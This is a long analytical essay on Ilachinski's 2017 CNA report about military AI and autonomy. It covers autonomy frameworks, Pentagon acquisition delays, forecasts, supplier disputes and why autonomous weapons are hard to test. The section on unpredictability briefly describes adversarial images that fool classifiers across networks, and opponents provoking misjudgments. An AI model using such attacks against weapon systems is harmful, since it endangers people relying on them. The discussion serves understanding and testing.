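# Andrew Ilachinski's 2017 CNA Report on Military AI and Autonomy

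## The report and what it means by autonomy

Andrew Ilachinski's *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* is a short report on the obstacles the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) faces in acquiring useful autonomous weapons. CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US Navy, published it in October 2017. It extends the executive summary of his far longer study, *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, which is dated January 2017 and has more than 725 footnotes. Ilachinski added an account of how game-playing programs learn, expanded some of the recommendations and wrote two new ones. The argument is otherwise the same in both.

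CNA runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy's federally funded research centre. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a later CNA study, explains that federal rules require the centre to work objectively and independently, and that its sponsors may accept, modify or reject its recommendations. Ilachinski is a theoretical physicist who specialises in complex adaptive systems, which are systems of many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. According to his CNA staff biography, *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D*, he developed two of the earliest agent-based models of land warfare. These models give each soldier or vehicle a few simple rules and simulate the battle that results from their interactions. They often produce emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole that is not written into the rules of any part. Ilachinski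 looks at autonomous weapons in the same way, especially robotic swarms, in which many robots coordinate through local rules without central control.

Both documents are exploratory literature reviews. Ilachinski ran no experiments and tested no weapons, so his claims are only as reliable as his sources, a fair number of which are press reports, and his judgement of them.

Two events prompted the report. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy is a set of peacetime policies for compensating for an opponent's advantage. In the 1950s the United States used nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet forces, and in the 1970s and 1980s it used precision weapons, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation to counter Soviet nuclear parity. The third strategy centred on AI, collaboration between people and machines, and autonomous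 unmanned systems. Ilachinski stresses that this time commercial firms, not the Pentagon, were developing nearly all of the key technology. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, which most experts had thought was 15 to 20 years away. One of its moves was so strange that Lee left the room, and Ilachinski expects military systems to surprise their operators in the same way.

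### Four gaps and twelve recommendations

Ilachinski identifies four gaps:

1. Commercial and academic AI moves much faster than the Pentagon buys. Years pass before a new system reaches initial operational capability, the point at which the forces can first use it.
2. The Pentagon underrates how unpredictable autonomous systems are, especially in changing surroundings and in the company of other autonomous systems. Its testing practices make no allowance for this.
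3. There is no agreed conceptual framework for autonomy that would connect theory, design, testing and operations.
4. Engineers design machines apart from any concept of operations, which is a plan of how a force will use a system in a mission. Planners then fit the machine into a plan made for people, human limits included.

Some of the numbered items overlap. Under the fourth heading Ilachinski complains again that purchasing is too slow, and the lack of a framework contributes to the testing problem, since testers have to know what they are measuring.

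Ilachinski makes twelve recommendations under the title "Recommended studies", none of which is for the Pentagon to buy or ban anything. Some would build common ground through a dialogue between commercial developers and the Pentagon, a framework for autonomy, and measures of how well autonomous systems perform. Others would improve prediction and testing through new kinds of simulation, new standards for accrediting autonomous systems, and an assessment of the data that military machine learning would need. For the use of these systems, Ilachinski recommends wargames to develop concepts of operations, and research on how people and machines work together and how to fit autonomous systems into the forces. The remaining studies would cover cyber risks, the operational effect of ethical objections or an international ban, and the full range of military uses for AI, from intelligence processing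 to electronic warfare.

The January summary had ten of these recommendations. The October version added the ones on training data and the full range of uses. Ilachinski observes that AlphaGo learned from a very large number of games, while government reports on autonomy had paid little attention to what data military systems would learn from.

Ilachinski proposes that organisations that do operational analysis, as CNA itself does, act as go-betweens for industry and the military. The core thesis of the January study is that AI offers such analysts "an enormous opportunity". The gaps may still be real, but CNA's line of work makes it less surprising that each one leads to a proposal for more analysis.

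### Automated, autonomous and armed

Ilachinski calls a system automated if it carries out pre-scripted actions, usually in a structured and unchanging setting. An autonomous system composes and selects its own courses of action towards a goal, and can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for. For example, an unmanned patrol boat that steers between waypoints entered by an officer is automated, however well it steers. It would be autonomous if the officer only ordered it to keep watch on a harbour mouth, and it plotted its own route and found a way round an unexpected fishing fleet.

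Now put a gun on it. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems that the Pentagon issued in 2012, has three classes of weapon, which differ in the part a human plays once the weapon is active. Ilachinski adopts them in the January study:

- As a semi-autonomous weapon (human "in the loop"), the boat may detect, track and rank approaching craft, but it engages only those that a person has selected.
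- As a supervised weapon (human "on the loop"), it selects and engages craft by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The operator needs time to notice a fault and to decide on a remedy, so this power to stop the boat always comes with a delay.
- As a fully autonomous weapon (human "out of the loop"), it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

How a weapon navigates does not affect which of these classes it belongs to. A boat that finds its own way for a week is still a semi-autonomous weapon if a person picks every target. Harpy, an Israeli munition, is harder to classify. It flies a search pattern over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Nobody selects the particular radar, so as a weapon Harpy looks fully autonomous. Yet it searches for targets using preset criteria, which is much closer to Ilachinski's definition of an automated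 system. The word "autonomous" therefore has two meanings here, one about how a machine copes with the unforeseen and one about who chooses the target.

In the January study, Ilachinski lists Harpy among the supervised weapons and, three pages later in the same chapter, among those with the human out of the loop. Such inconsistency from a specialist about a well-known weapon is a reason to take seriously his complaint about the lack of a common language.

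### Why a scale of autonomy fails

Engineers have long tried to settle the matter with numbers. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank introduced the first such scale in 1978, and many later ones build on it. At level 1 the human makes every decision. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. (The January study gives levels 6 and 7 in identical words, evidently a copying slip. In the usual version, level 7 is a computer that acts and then must inform the human.)

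The patrol boat may plot its route at level 10 on this scale, avoid other vessels at level 7 and fire its gun at level 5, so no single number describes the whole boat. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by scoring four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. That is an improvement, but Ilachinski also objects that the middle levels are vague, the scoring is partly subjective, and schemes that run up to "fully autonomous" rarely define "fully". He thinks the worst flaw is that the scales leave out the mission and its surroundings. Researchers also disagree on which way the scale should run with respect to people, as some assume that a more autonomous robot needs less interaction with humans and others that it needs more, or more sophisticated, interaction.

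The Defense Science Board, a committee of experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2012 that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. Ilachinski quotes its reasons at length, and they would apply even if the levels were precisely defined. The Board held that every autonomous system is a joint system of humans and machines, but a level describes only the machine. If managers treat the levels as a development plan, programmers concentrate on the machine and neglect the displays that would show an operator whether it is still pursuing the right task. The force then needs extra people when something unforeseen happens. Levels also give designers no milestones, since "level 7" does not specify anything to build.

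Ilachinski counts trust as part of the same gap. An operator who trusts a machine too much will overlook its mistakes, and one who trusts it too little won't use it. The Board warned in 2016 that "inappropriate calibration" of trust would lead to misapplied systems, but Ilachinski thinks it offered only "a tepid definition" of trust and little guidance on how to apply it.

### ALFUS: three scores in place of one

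The January study covers two attempts at something better than a scale. The more developed is ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, volume II*, set out its models. NIST motivates the approach with a washing machine. Nobody touches it during a wash, yet nobody thinks it highly autonomous. Human absence is therefore a poor measure by itself, and ALFUS has three axes:

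- Mission complexity covers such things as the number of subtasks, the collaboration they require and how much replanning the machine must do on the way.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles, electronic interference and the rate at which all of these change.
- Human independence, which Ilachinski calls human interface, covers the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes, the share of the plan that a human wrote, and the kind of order the machine can accept, from "turn the rudder" up to a whole mission.

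Each axis has several metrics, and the axis score is a weighted average of the metric scores. Strictly speaking, the "autonomy level" in ALFUS is the score for human independence alone, and the other two scores provide context.

NIST proposes measuring environmental complexity by dividing the number of choices open to the machine by the number of correct ones. If the patrol boat can take any of eight headings on open water and all eight are safe, the ratio is 8/8, or 1. If only two are safe in a crowded channel, it is 8/2, or 4. If none is safe, complexity is infinite. NIST recognises that the ratio misses some things. A bridge barely wider than the vehicle may leave no wrong choices and still be hard to cross, so the measure also needs a separate grade for difficulty.

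This example uses invented numbers to score the boat from 0 to 10 on each axis in two settings. In the first, the boat surveys an empty bay. The operator steers 10 per cent of the time, for a score of 9, and wrote 20 per cent of the plan, for a score of 8. Weighted equally, these give a human independence score of 8.5. In the second, the same boat with the same software escorts a tanker through a crowded harbour at night. The operator steers 60 per cent of the time (a score of 4) and wrote half the plan (a score of 5), so human independence is 4.5. The other scores are guesses.

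| | Survey of an empty bay | Escort through a crowded harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Human independence | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Mission complexity | 2 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the three | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The boat's autonomy level is almost twice as high in the bay as in the harbour, but its average score is higher in the harbour, where a person was steering for most of the trip. If human independence has weight *w* and the other two axes share the rest equally, the bay scores 8.5*w* + 1.5(1 − *w*) and the harbour 4.5*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*). The bay therefore scores higher only when *w* is above 0.6, and ALFUS has no rule for choosing *w*. NIST allows for a single index of this kind but calls it "probably an over-simplified index".

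The three separate scores are more informative, but they also have problems. NIST left several measures "to be defined" and found that the axes overlap, since a mission is hard partly because of where it takes place. It also noted that an average can mislead. A boat with poor perception cannot carry out clever tactics, so the lower of those two scores may be the more relevant one. Ilachinski credits ALFUS with taking mission and surroundings into account, but he also lists its faults. It has no standard way to break a mission into tasks. Ten grades on each of three axes yield 1,000 possible levels, too many to be useful. It is also based on the assumption that more autonomy is better, when a remote-controlled robot may be the best choice for disarming a bomb. An Army Corps of Engineers report he quotes found ALFUS "too vague and too complex" for testing.

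The other attempt is the Defense Science Board's own 2012 sketch, the Autonomous System Reference Framework. Its three parts cover how decisions are divided among commanders, operators and machines, how that division shifts during a mission, and the trade-offs designers make, such as giving up resilience for efficiency. The framework fits the Board's view of people and machines as one system, but Ilachinski finds it even less specific than ALFUS.

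Ilachinski recommends that the Pentagon develop a framework around its own missions. He also gives a reason to doubt that a universal framework is possible. As machines come closer to full autonomy, he writes, describing their behaviour will become more like describing human behaviour, which nobody should expect to capture in a few dimensions. A framework for one type of mission looks much more attainable.

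### From definitions to checklists

CNA returned to the problem in 2021, at the Navy's request. Stumborg and colleagues wanted to know what a commander or an engineer should consider before transferring a decision to a machine. They started from existing documents rather than a theory of autonomy. They read almost 200, including military targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, material on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and papers from groups that want autonomous weapons banned, and copied out every concern they found, which gave 4,641 entries. They removed duplicates, along with concerns that autonomy does not itself create, that are neither legal nor ethical, or that nobody could measure or act on. They phrased the remaining 565 as questions, sorted them into 13 categories and sent them to Pentagon specialists for comment.

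The categories that concern people are continuous legal accountability, command and control, teamwork between humans and machines, training, the presence of persons and objects that the law protects, and civil rights. Others cover whether the machine has been tested adequately and the logs kept before and during operations. The rest cover whether autonomy is necessary, whether its degree is adjustable, how long and how far the mission runs, and whether everyone involved uses the same terms. Ilachinski had noted the lack of a common language, and the last of these categories makes it a checklist item.

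A typical question is whether the machine can report its own malfunctions to the operator. If the answer is "no", the commander can still use the machine but knows there is a risk to reduce or accept. The study speaks of "degrees" of autonomy on the grounds that attempts to define fixed levels impede progress. The Defense Science Board had taken a similar view nine years earlier. The study proposes handling other disputed words similarly. For instance, the Pentagon's ethical principles require AI to be "traceable", and the study would count a system as traceable if an engineer can answer "yes" to 53 questions about its data, software and hardware.

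This is more usable than ALFUS, since an engineer can put a question into a contract, and the answers can change with the mission. It is also narrower than what Ilachinski asked for, because a list of risks does not explain how theory, design and operations relate to each other or provide a way to compare two machines. The authors did not rank the questions, which is reasonable, since the ability to recognise a surrender came up in only two of their documents but plainly matters more than that frequency would imply. They concede that some of the wording is still vague, such as "suspect" in a question about the origin of training data.

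In 2021 the Pentagon's official dictionary of military terms had no entry for AI or autonomy, which Stumborg and colleagues took to mean that no accepted definitions existed. They recommended that the Pentagon maintain their questions as a standard joint list. There is no public sign that it has done so, or that any other common framework was in use across the Pentagon in 2025 or 2026. The lack of public evidence does not prove that there was none, and individual programmes may well have their own schemes. The whole department does share Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 revision keeps the three classes of weapon, which still depend on who selects the target and not on the mission or its surroundings.

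## The speed of AI progress and of military purchasing

The first gap Ilachinski describes is between the pace of commercial AI and the pace of Pentagon purchasing. In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2017), he puts the average time from an analysis of alternatives (a study comparing ways to meet a military need) to initial operational capability at 91 months. Even information technology programmes have averaged 81 months. Over roughly the same span, AI researchers went from their first experiments with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) on graphics processors in 2009 to beating Lee Sedol at Go in 2016.

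That comparison favours the researchers, because AlphaGo had to win one match with its makers at hand, while a military system has to work for years in the hands of people who did not build it. The 91 months also include testing, which Ilachinski wants more of. A consumer product is a fairer comparison, and William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, used one in a speech that DefenceTalk reproduced. He said Apple took 24 months to conceive, develop, test and begin selling the iPhone, and that in the same time the Pentagon would barely have a budget document.

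### Where the figures come from

Ilachinski takes the 91 months from the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Policies and Procedures for the Acquisition of Information Technology* (2009), where the number has a narrower meaning, the average for 32 major automated information systems. These are large computer systems, not weapons. Of the 91 months, the analysis of alternatives took 14, an economic analysis 29, and development and testing 48.

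In the January study, Ilachinski gives the same two figures, again with no separate source for the 81 months. That number probably comes from Lynn, who used it in the iPhone speech for the time between an information technology programme's first funding and its entry into operation. *Battlefield Success Depends on Technology Development* (2009), an official account of a speech Lynn gave that November, gives "more than six and a half years" for the same interval. If this is right, both averages describe computer systems and differ mainly in the point from which the time is measured, so the "even" has no basis.

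The slip understates Ilachinski's case, because major weapons take longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the Pentagon for Congress, reviews the costliest programmes every year. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 programmes that had reached initial operational capability took 132 months on average, and 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take 149. GAO counts from programme start, which normally comes after the analysis of alternatives, so counting as Ilachinski does would give longer times still. But GAO's sample includes many submarines, aircraft and satellites, and a cheap drone need not take nearly as long. For information technology, GAO reported delays in 2025 rather than total times. Seven of 24 business systems had been delayed by 3 to 48 months since January 2023.

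### A programme begun in October 2017

If the Pentagon had begun studying an AI system when the October report came out and had worked at the Board's average pace, the system would have reached the forces in May 2025.

| Date | Stage of the programme | AI outside the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Analysis of alternatives begins | DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learns Go without any human games; programs label photographs well but cannot hold a useful conversation |
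| December 2018 | Economic analysis begins | Google's BERT, two months old, answers questions about a passage of text |
| May 2021 | Development begins | OpenAI's GPT-3, a year old, writes fluent but unreliable prose |
| September 2024 | Operational testing begins | OpenAI's o1 reasons step by step through mathematics and coding problems |
| May 2025 | The forces first use the system | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 can work on a software task for several hours |

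The third row matters most. The Board describes the usual method as a "waterfall", in which a programme fixes its increments in advance and delivers them in order. Any change to the plan requires a new baseline, which generally triggers a full review. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eighteen months into this programme's development. Its managers could have ignored ChatGPT and delivered something obsolete, or reopened the plan and delivered late. Staff turnover adds to the problem. The timeline in the January study allows about three years for a personnel rotation and two for a technology cycle, so a 91-month programme would outlast two sets of managers and nearly four generations of equipment.

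The Board proposed delivering useful increments in about 18 months or less and letting the requirements change as users gained experience. OCX, the control system for the newest GPS satellites, shows what can happen otherwise. It spent more than 13 years and $7 billion in development before the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it in late 2025. According to GAO, the programme had neglected feedback from users, and the list of unresolved problems kept growing.

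Starting with a commercial product doesn't help much if the rest of the acquisition goes badly. The Army based its augmented-reality headgear for close combat on Microsoft's HoloLens, but GAO found in June 2026 that three acquisition efforts over eight years had yet to deliver an operational capability.

### How the forecasts turned out

Ilachinski warns that even AI experts cannot predict how the field will evolve in the near term, but he makes several forecasts.

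The most precise concerns computing. A chart in the October report plots the number of operations per second that $1,000 will buy, and Ilachinski expects the curve to reach the raw power of a human brain in about a decade, which means around 2027. He puts that power at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. He does not specify how precise an operation has to be, and the verdict depends on it. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, can serve as a test:

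- With 32-bit numbers, a standard format for graphics and general computing, it performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second. That is 18 times too few for even the bottom of the range.
- With 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, it performs about 9 × 10^14 and just misses.
- Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10^15, which is inside the range, but this figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

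None of these reaches 10^16. The low-precision figures are meaningful because trained neural networks often run well on coarse numbers. But on a constant 32-bit count, progress was far slower than the chart implies. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which cost $699 in 2017, provided about 1.6 × 10^13 operations per second for each $1,000. Computing per dollar therefore had to improve about 60-fold in ten years to reach 10^15, and it improved about 3.5-fold in the first eight. Ilachinski says that nothing magical happens at the threshold. The language models that changed the field also ran in data centres that cost billions, so forecasting the price of a brain's worth of computing on a desk was not very informative.

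Ilachinski was right that industry would lead in AI and the Pentagon would follow, although this was already true in 2017. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for their most advanced AI. All four were selling to the military what they had developed for a much larger civilian market.

Ilachinski reports China's declared goal of becoming the dominant AI power by 2030, but does not présent it as his own prediction. The plan that Beijing published in July 2017 set a slightly more modest goal, to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The 2030 deadline has not yet passed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, four months after o1's first public version. This does not make China dominant, but Ilachinski was right to treat it as a serious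 competitor, even though his main evidence at the time was a count of conference papers.

Ilachinski bases his forecast for AI in cyber operations on the progress of self-driving cars. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless cars in which no entrant got further than 5 per cent of the course. Ilachinski writes that self-driving cars were commercially available a dozen or so years later. He sees no reason why AI for cyber operations should not improve in the same way after DARPA's first contest for it in 2016. He was wrong about the cars, because in 2017 nobody could buy one that drove itself without supervision. Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020.

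The conclusion has held up much better, and cyber AI has arguably moved faster than the cars did. In 2016 the machines attacked and defended small programs that DARPA had written for the purpose. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams and came last. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the entrants searched widely used open-source software. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The entrants combined older testing tools with large language models, a technology Ilachinski did not foresee.

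Ilachinski's largest miss was language. In the January study, he writes that people and machines would ideally work together through spoken dialogue, but correctly says that this was beyond the state of the art. The October report lists translating human goals into computer instructions among the unsolved technical challenges, as part of the "long-standing" problem of natural language. In June 2017, between the two documents, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind the large language models that followed. An operator can now give a machine an order in ordinary English and ask it why it did something, although its explanation may not be true. Ilachinski was right to expect different branches of AI to advance at different rates, but he could not tell which would jump ahead, and few specialists could have predicted it either.

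### What has changed in purchasing

Ilachinski saw little reform of the purchasing process itself by 2017, only workarounds. One was the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which defence secretary Ashton Carter had set up in 2015 to buy from commercial technology firms. In the October report, Ilachinski still wonders whether "Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter's" unit will survive into the next administration, which had taken office nine months earlier, so the sentence must be left over from the January version. The unit survived and dropped the word "Experimental" in 2018, and in 2023 the Pentagon made it report directly to the defence secretary. It relies on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules and can allow a successful prototype to go into production without another competition.

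The Pentagon tried the same approach on a larger scale with Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported that by January 2025 its prospects depended on a new administration. When the deadline came that August, press accounts put the number delivered in the hundreds. Replicator had failed by its own standard but was a partial success by Ilachinski's, since two years is about a quarter of 91 months.

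Orders have since grown much larger. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a second competition. Production may lag behind orders, however. A month earlier, Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that the winners of the first competition were short of parts.

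Large delivery totals also need to be broken down by type. The Pentagon announced in November that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East that year, at a cost of about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that over 24,000 of these were defences against drones. The rest included about 1,300 attack drones and 100 unmanned vessels.

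The clearest sign of change at the Navy, CNA's main client, is its September 2026 choice of Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies to build ten medium unmanned surface vessels each, at an average of about $40 million per vessel. Harper (2026), in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships*, reported that the first should arrive before the end of fiscal 2027, within a year of the order. The Navy used other transaction agreements here too. It first tested at sea whether the vessels could perceive their surroundings, obey the rules for preventing collisions and complete a long mission. These tests covered seamanship, not combat, and delivery does not mean initial operational capability. An order of this size also came a decade after DARPA launched a prototype forerunner of these vessels, Sea Hunter, in 2016. The Navy's purchasing organisation has also been unstable. In August it removed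 its head of acquisition for robotic systems after eight months, according to Barrett (2026), in *Navy removes the head of its drone program*.

Serious reform of the ordinary purchasing process, which Ilachinski considered effectively unchanged, began in 2025. In March the defence secretary told the services to prefer a separate, faster pathway for software. In April the president ordered faster and more flexible purchasing, and in November the Pentagon issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy. The strategy would replace the analysis of alternatives, the study from which Ilachinski counts his 91 months. Congress added its own changes in the defence act for 2026, including more emphasis on commercial products.

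None of this has yet shortened the average, which was still 12 years in GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* of December 2026. GAO also found that the services' plans did not fully adopt the practices of leading companies, such as developing a product in repeated cycles and letting the managers of a group of programmes make trade-offs among them. The average is a poor test of recent reforms, though, because a typical programme that finishes in 2026 began in about 2014.

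The "middle tier" pathway, an older reform, offers better evidence. It lets a programme skip much of the usual process if it can produce a prototype or field a system within five years. Of 40 large programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, GAO found that 18 did so with immature technologies, and several have finished without producing anything the forces could use. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technologies and reached full production within five years, but it is an update of an aircraft that first flew in 1972. A faster process seems to work when the engineering is largely done. This is a problem for AI, because a language model or vision system that is already a finished product for office use can still be immature as a component of a weapon.

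Faster purchasing also has drawbacks. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that cuts to the workforce that oversees testing had let weapons reach the forces with undocumented shortfalls. Ilachinski asks for faster purchasing to address the first gap he identifies and more demanding tests to address the second, but he does not explain how the Pentagon could have both.

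### Suppliers with conditions

Ilachinski treats the military's dependence on industry as a problem of pace and communication. He considers that autonomous weapons might be banned internationally, but not that a supplier might refuse a particular use.

The first major case involved Project Maven, which Ilachinski mentions in passing. The Pentagon set up the project in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video using machine learning, and Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". They feared that the work would damage public trust and contribute to killing. Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review, but that June they decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Robert Work, who had started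 Maven as deputy defence secretary, argued that the software could save lives and that Google was inconsistent in refusing the Pentagon while opening an AI centre in China. Other companies took over the work. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to achieve this.

A harsher dispute followed in early 2026. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that the law and its own policies already limited both uses, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were not reliable enough to select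 and engage targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens. In late February, after Amodei refused to drop the exclusions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain label in court.

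Each side had a reasonable point. A commander cannot plan around a tool that its maker may withdraw, and elected governments, not companies, normally decide how a country fights. But the maker of a model often knows its failures better than the buyer does, and refusing to sell it for a purpose the maker cannot support is ordinary engineering caution. More of the dialogue Ilachinski recommends would not have settled this, because the two sides disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon can reduce the risk by keeping several suppliers and by settling permitted uses before building a model into a system. Both steps are harder for a buyer that needs years to replace a component.

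## Why autonomous weapons surprise their operators and are hard to test

Amodei's objection that current models are too unreliable to choose targets is close to the second gap in the October report, the underrated unpredictability of autonomous systems. Ilachinski's argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can read the rules by which a trained neural network works, including the people who trained it.
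2. An autonomous machine is a complex adaptive system, so nobody can work out its overall behaviour from its parts.
3. Systems with complex interactions and tight coupling sooner or later fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
4. Autonomous weapons are systems of this kind, and tests that check a list of expected behaviours will miss the unexpected ones.

### Move 37 and the unreadable network

AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. They trained on about 30 million moves by strong human players, and AlphaGo then played several million games against itself. This training produced a vast set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why AlphaGo played the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol. Ilachinski considers the same opacity "all but guaranteed" in military systems built with similar methods.

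Ilachinski makes AlphaGo sound slightly more mysterious than it was. CNA's January study wrongly describes it as choosing moves without looking ahead, an error the October report corrects. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, and DeepMind's researchers could inspect some of the numbers afterwards. The first network had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, but the search still selected it. This explains how the program arrived at the move, but not what it had learned about Go that made the move good.

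Move 78 of the fourth game is a better warning about failure than AlphaGo's Move 37, which was an excellent move. Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated about as improbable as Move 37, and the program misjudged the position for several turns and lost its only game of the match. A military opponent would look for moves that cause this kind of misjudgment.

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In the January study's example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then confidently labels it a gibbon after a change too slight for a person to notice. Other networks often misclassify such images too, even when they were trained on different data, so an enemy might prepare one without a copy of the weapon's software.

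### Can people understand a superhuman program?

Ilachinski describes a "fundamental tradeoff" between an AI reaching a given level of performance and humans being able to understand how it does so. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They tried to extract ideas that human players lacked from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing itself.

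For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search. They then looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line, and treated it as a candidate concept. Many candidates were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters:

- To see whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They then checked how often this student chose AlphaZero's move in new positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
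- To see whether it was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts survived. Four top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside, while AlphaZero brings its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board.

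Four people are a small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement, since they were compared with their own earlier results. The experiment with student networks had a better control, in which networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on positions chosen for a concept.

Ilachinski's trade-off is therefore wrong as a strict either-or, because AlphaZero became partly understandable without getting weaker. But a grandmaster who has learned a few of its ideas still cannot predict its next move. And in chess, unlike in a harbour at night, the whole position is visible and a strong program can check the answer.

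### Behaviour that is in none of the parts

Suppose ten autonomous patrol boats guard a harbour mouth. Each has orders to investigate the nearest unknown craft and to help any neighbour that reports a threat. One boat mistakes a drifting container for a threat, its neighbours come to help, their reports draw in others, and soon the harbour is unguarded. This is called emergent behaviour, because the boats abandon the harbour together although none of them has a rule for doing so. The January study notes that there is no general method for deriving a swarm's behaviour from the rules of its members.

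The study calls even a single unmanned vehicle a "prototypical" complex adaptive system, since its sensors, planning software and motors respond to one another and to the surroundings. By that standard a modern car would probably qualify too, so the label does not show how unpredictable a particular machine is. A system can also be unpredictable in detail but reliable overall. Commentators could not foresee AlphaGo's moves, but by the fourth game they had good reason to expect it to win. A commander mainly needs to know the limits of what a weapon might do, and emergent behavior is a problem when it exceeds those limits.

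### Perrow's worst corner

Ilachinski relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) for the claim that accidents are inevitable. Perrow classifies systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if they follow an expected sequence, and complex if parts can affect each other in ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. Coupling is loose if there is time and room to recover from a fault, and tight if one fault quickly leads to the next. The examples below are Perrow's, except for autonomous weapons, and the consequences are based on the January study.

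| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Post office: staff can isolate a fault and carry on | Dam: failures are predictable, but designers must build in the remedies beforehand |
| Complex interactions | University: surprises are common, but people can improvise | Nuclear power station, autonomous weapons: faults spread quickly, and a local repair can make matters worse |

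Ilachinski says that autonomous weapons "inarguably" belong in the bottom right corner, because their many parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack when something goes wrong. He uses "linear" in its mathematical sense, in which small causes have proportionately small effects. Perrow uses the word differently, and a system can be complex in Perrow's sense without having disproportionate effects.

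Whether coupling is tight depends on the mission. If a patrol boat's engine stops in an empty bay, the boat drifts until somebody collects it. If the same boat may fire at fast-approaching craft and meets another navy's autonomous boats with similar orders, a misreading could start a battle within seconds. Designers can add slack, such as a delay before firing, but this sacrifices speed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. For systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, the study advises that the people closest to a fault analyse it slowly and carefully, which tight coupling rarely allows. Perrow recognised this dilemma, because tight coupling calls for immediate obedience to a central authority while complex interactions call for local discretion.

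The study's main illustration of a "normal" accident is the crash of a DC-10 airliner at Chicago in 1979. The flaps on the leading edge of one wing retracted, and two warning systems failed. Investigators concluded that a qualified crew could have coped with any one of these events, but not with all three at such a critical moment. But all three happened because an engine and its mounting tore off the wing. Investigators traced that to damage from a faulty maintenance procedure, so better maintenance would have prevented the crash.

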